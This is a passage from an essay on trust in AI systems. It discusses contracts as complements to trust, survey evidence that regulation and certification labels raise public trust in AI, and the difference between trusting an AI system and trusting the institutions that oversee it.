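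The researchers describe trust and contracts as complements at least as much as substitutes. This may be a little strong for a study of four cases, since only the drug project clearly contradicts the idea that they are substitutes, and the researchers could not interview the companies themselves. But that project is enough to show that a detailed contract need not signal distrust.

The findings are less encouraging for someone who depends on an AI provider. The drug companies were about equally dependent on each other, invested equal sums and negotiated their own terms. A traveller is more like the food company, because the stronger party wrote the contract. A written agreement could still be useful as a record. If the traveller and the agent write down the budget, the dates and what the agent may do without asking, an honest misunderstanding becomes less likely, and the bank or a court can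 see what the traveller authorised.

### Trust in the system or in the institution

Governments often justify regulation by its effect on trust. The European Commission, for example, claims that the AI Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a global survey of 48,340 people by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, found that 70 percent thought AI regulation was necessary, while only 43 percent thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. It also found that 83 percent said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if measures such as human oversight and independent assurance were in place.

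An earlier survey by Gillespie's group, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered 17 countries. Confidence in safeguards and in the organisations behind AI predicted trust in AI more strongly than the other factors examined, such as perceived benefits and risks. This is only a correlation, and people who are trusting in general may well give favourable answers about both AI and the law.

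Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested the effect more directly in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. They asked 302 people about AI in several situations, with and without a label certifying that an independent auditor had approved the system. The label increased trust and willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. But the situations were hypothetical, and a label can reassure people even if the audit was poor.

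None of these studies can show whether people trust the AI system itself or the institution behind it. Researchers could test this by asking people whether they would still use the system if the law or label disappeared. Those who would stop are relying on the regulator or auditor, a kind of trust in impersonal structures that McKnight and Chervany would call system trust. Those who would continue may trust the AI system itself, even if the law may have first persuaded them to try it.

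Regulation can also improve a system without its users thinking about the law. If required testing leads a developer to fix a fault, users may trust the agent because it works well, just as most drivers trust their brakes without knowing the safety standards. Klein Woolthuis and colleagues cite Luhmann's view that legal norms work mostly by shaping what people expect, before anyone considers going to court. They also describe research suggesting that tight regulation and strong business associations in Germany let managers trust each other as representatives of their firms. In Britain and America, where such institutions are weaker, firms tend to write more detailed contracts.

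Trust in an institution can be misplaced too. The EU postponed the oversight duties for high-risk systems by 16 months and withdrew its proposal on AI liability. The people those measures would have protected had no control over either decision. But a regulator's fines, published incident reports and record of keeping deadlines give people more evidence of whether it deserves trust than most AI systems provide.
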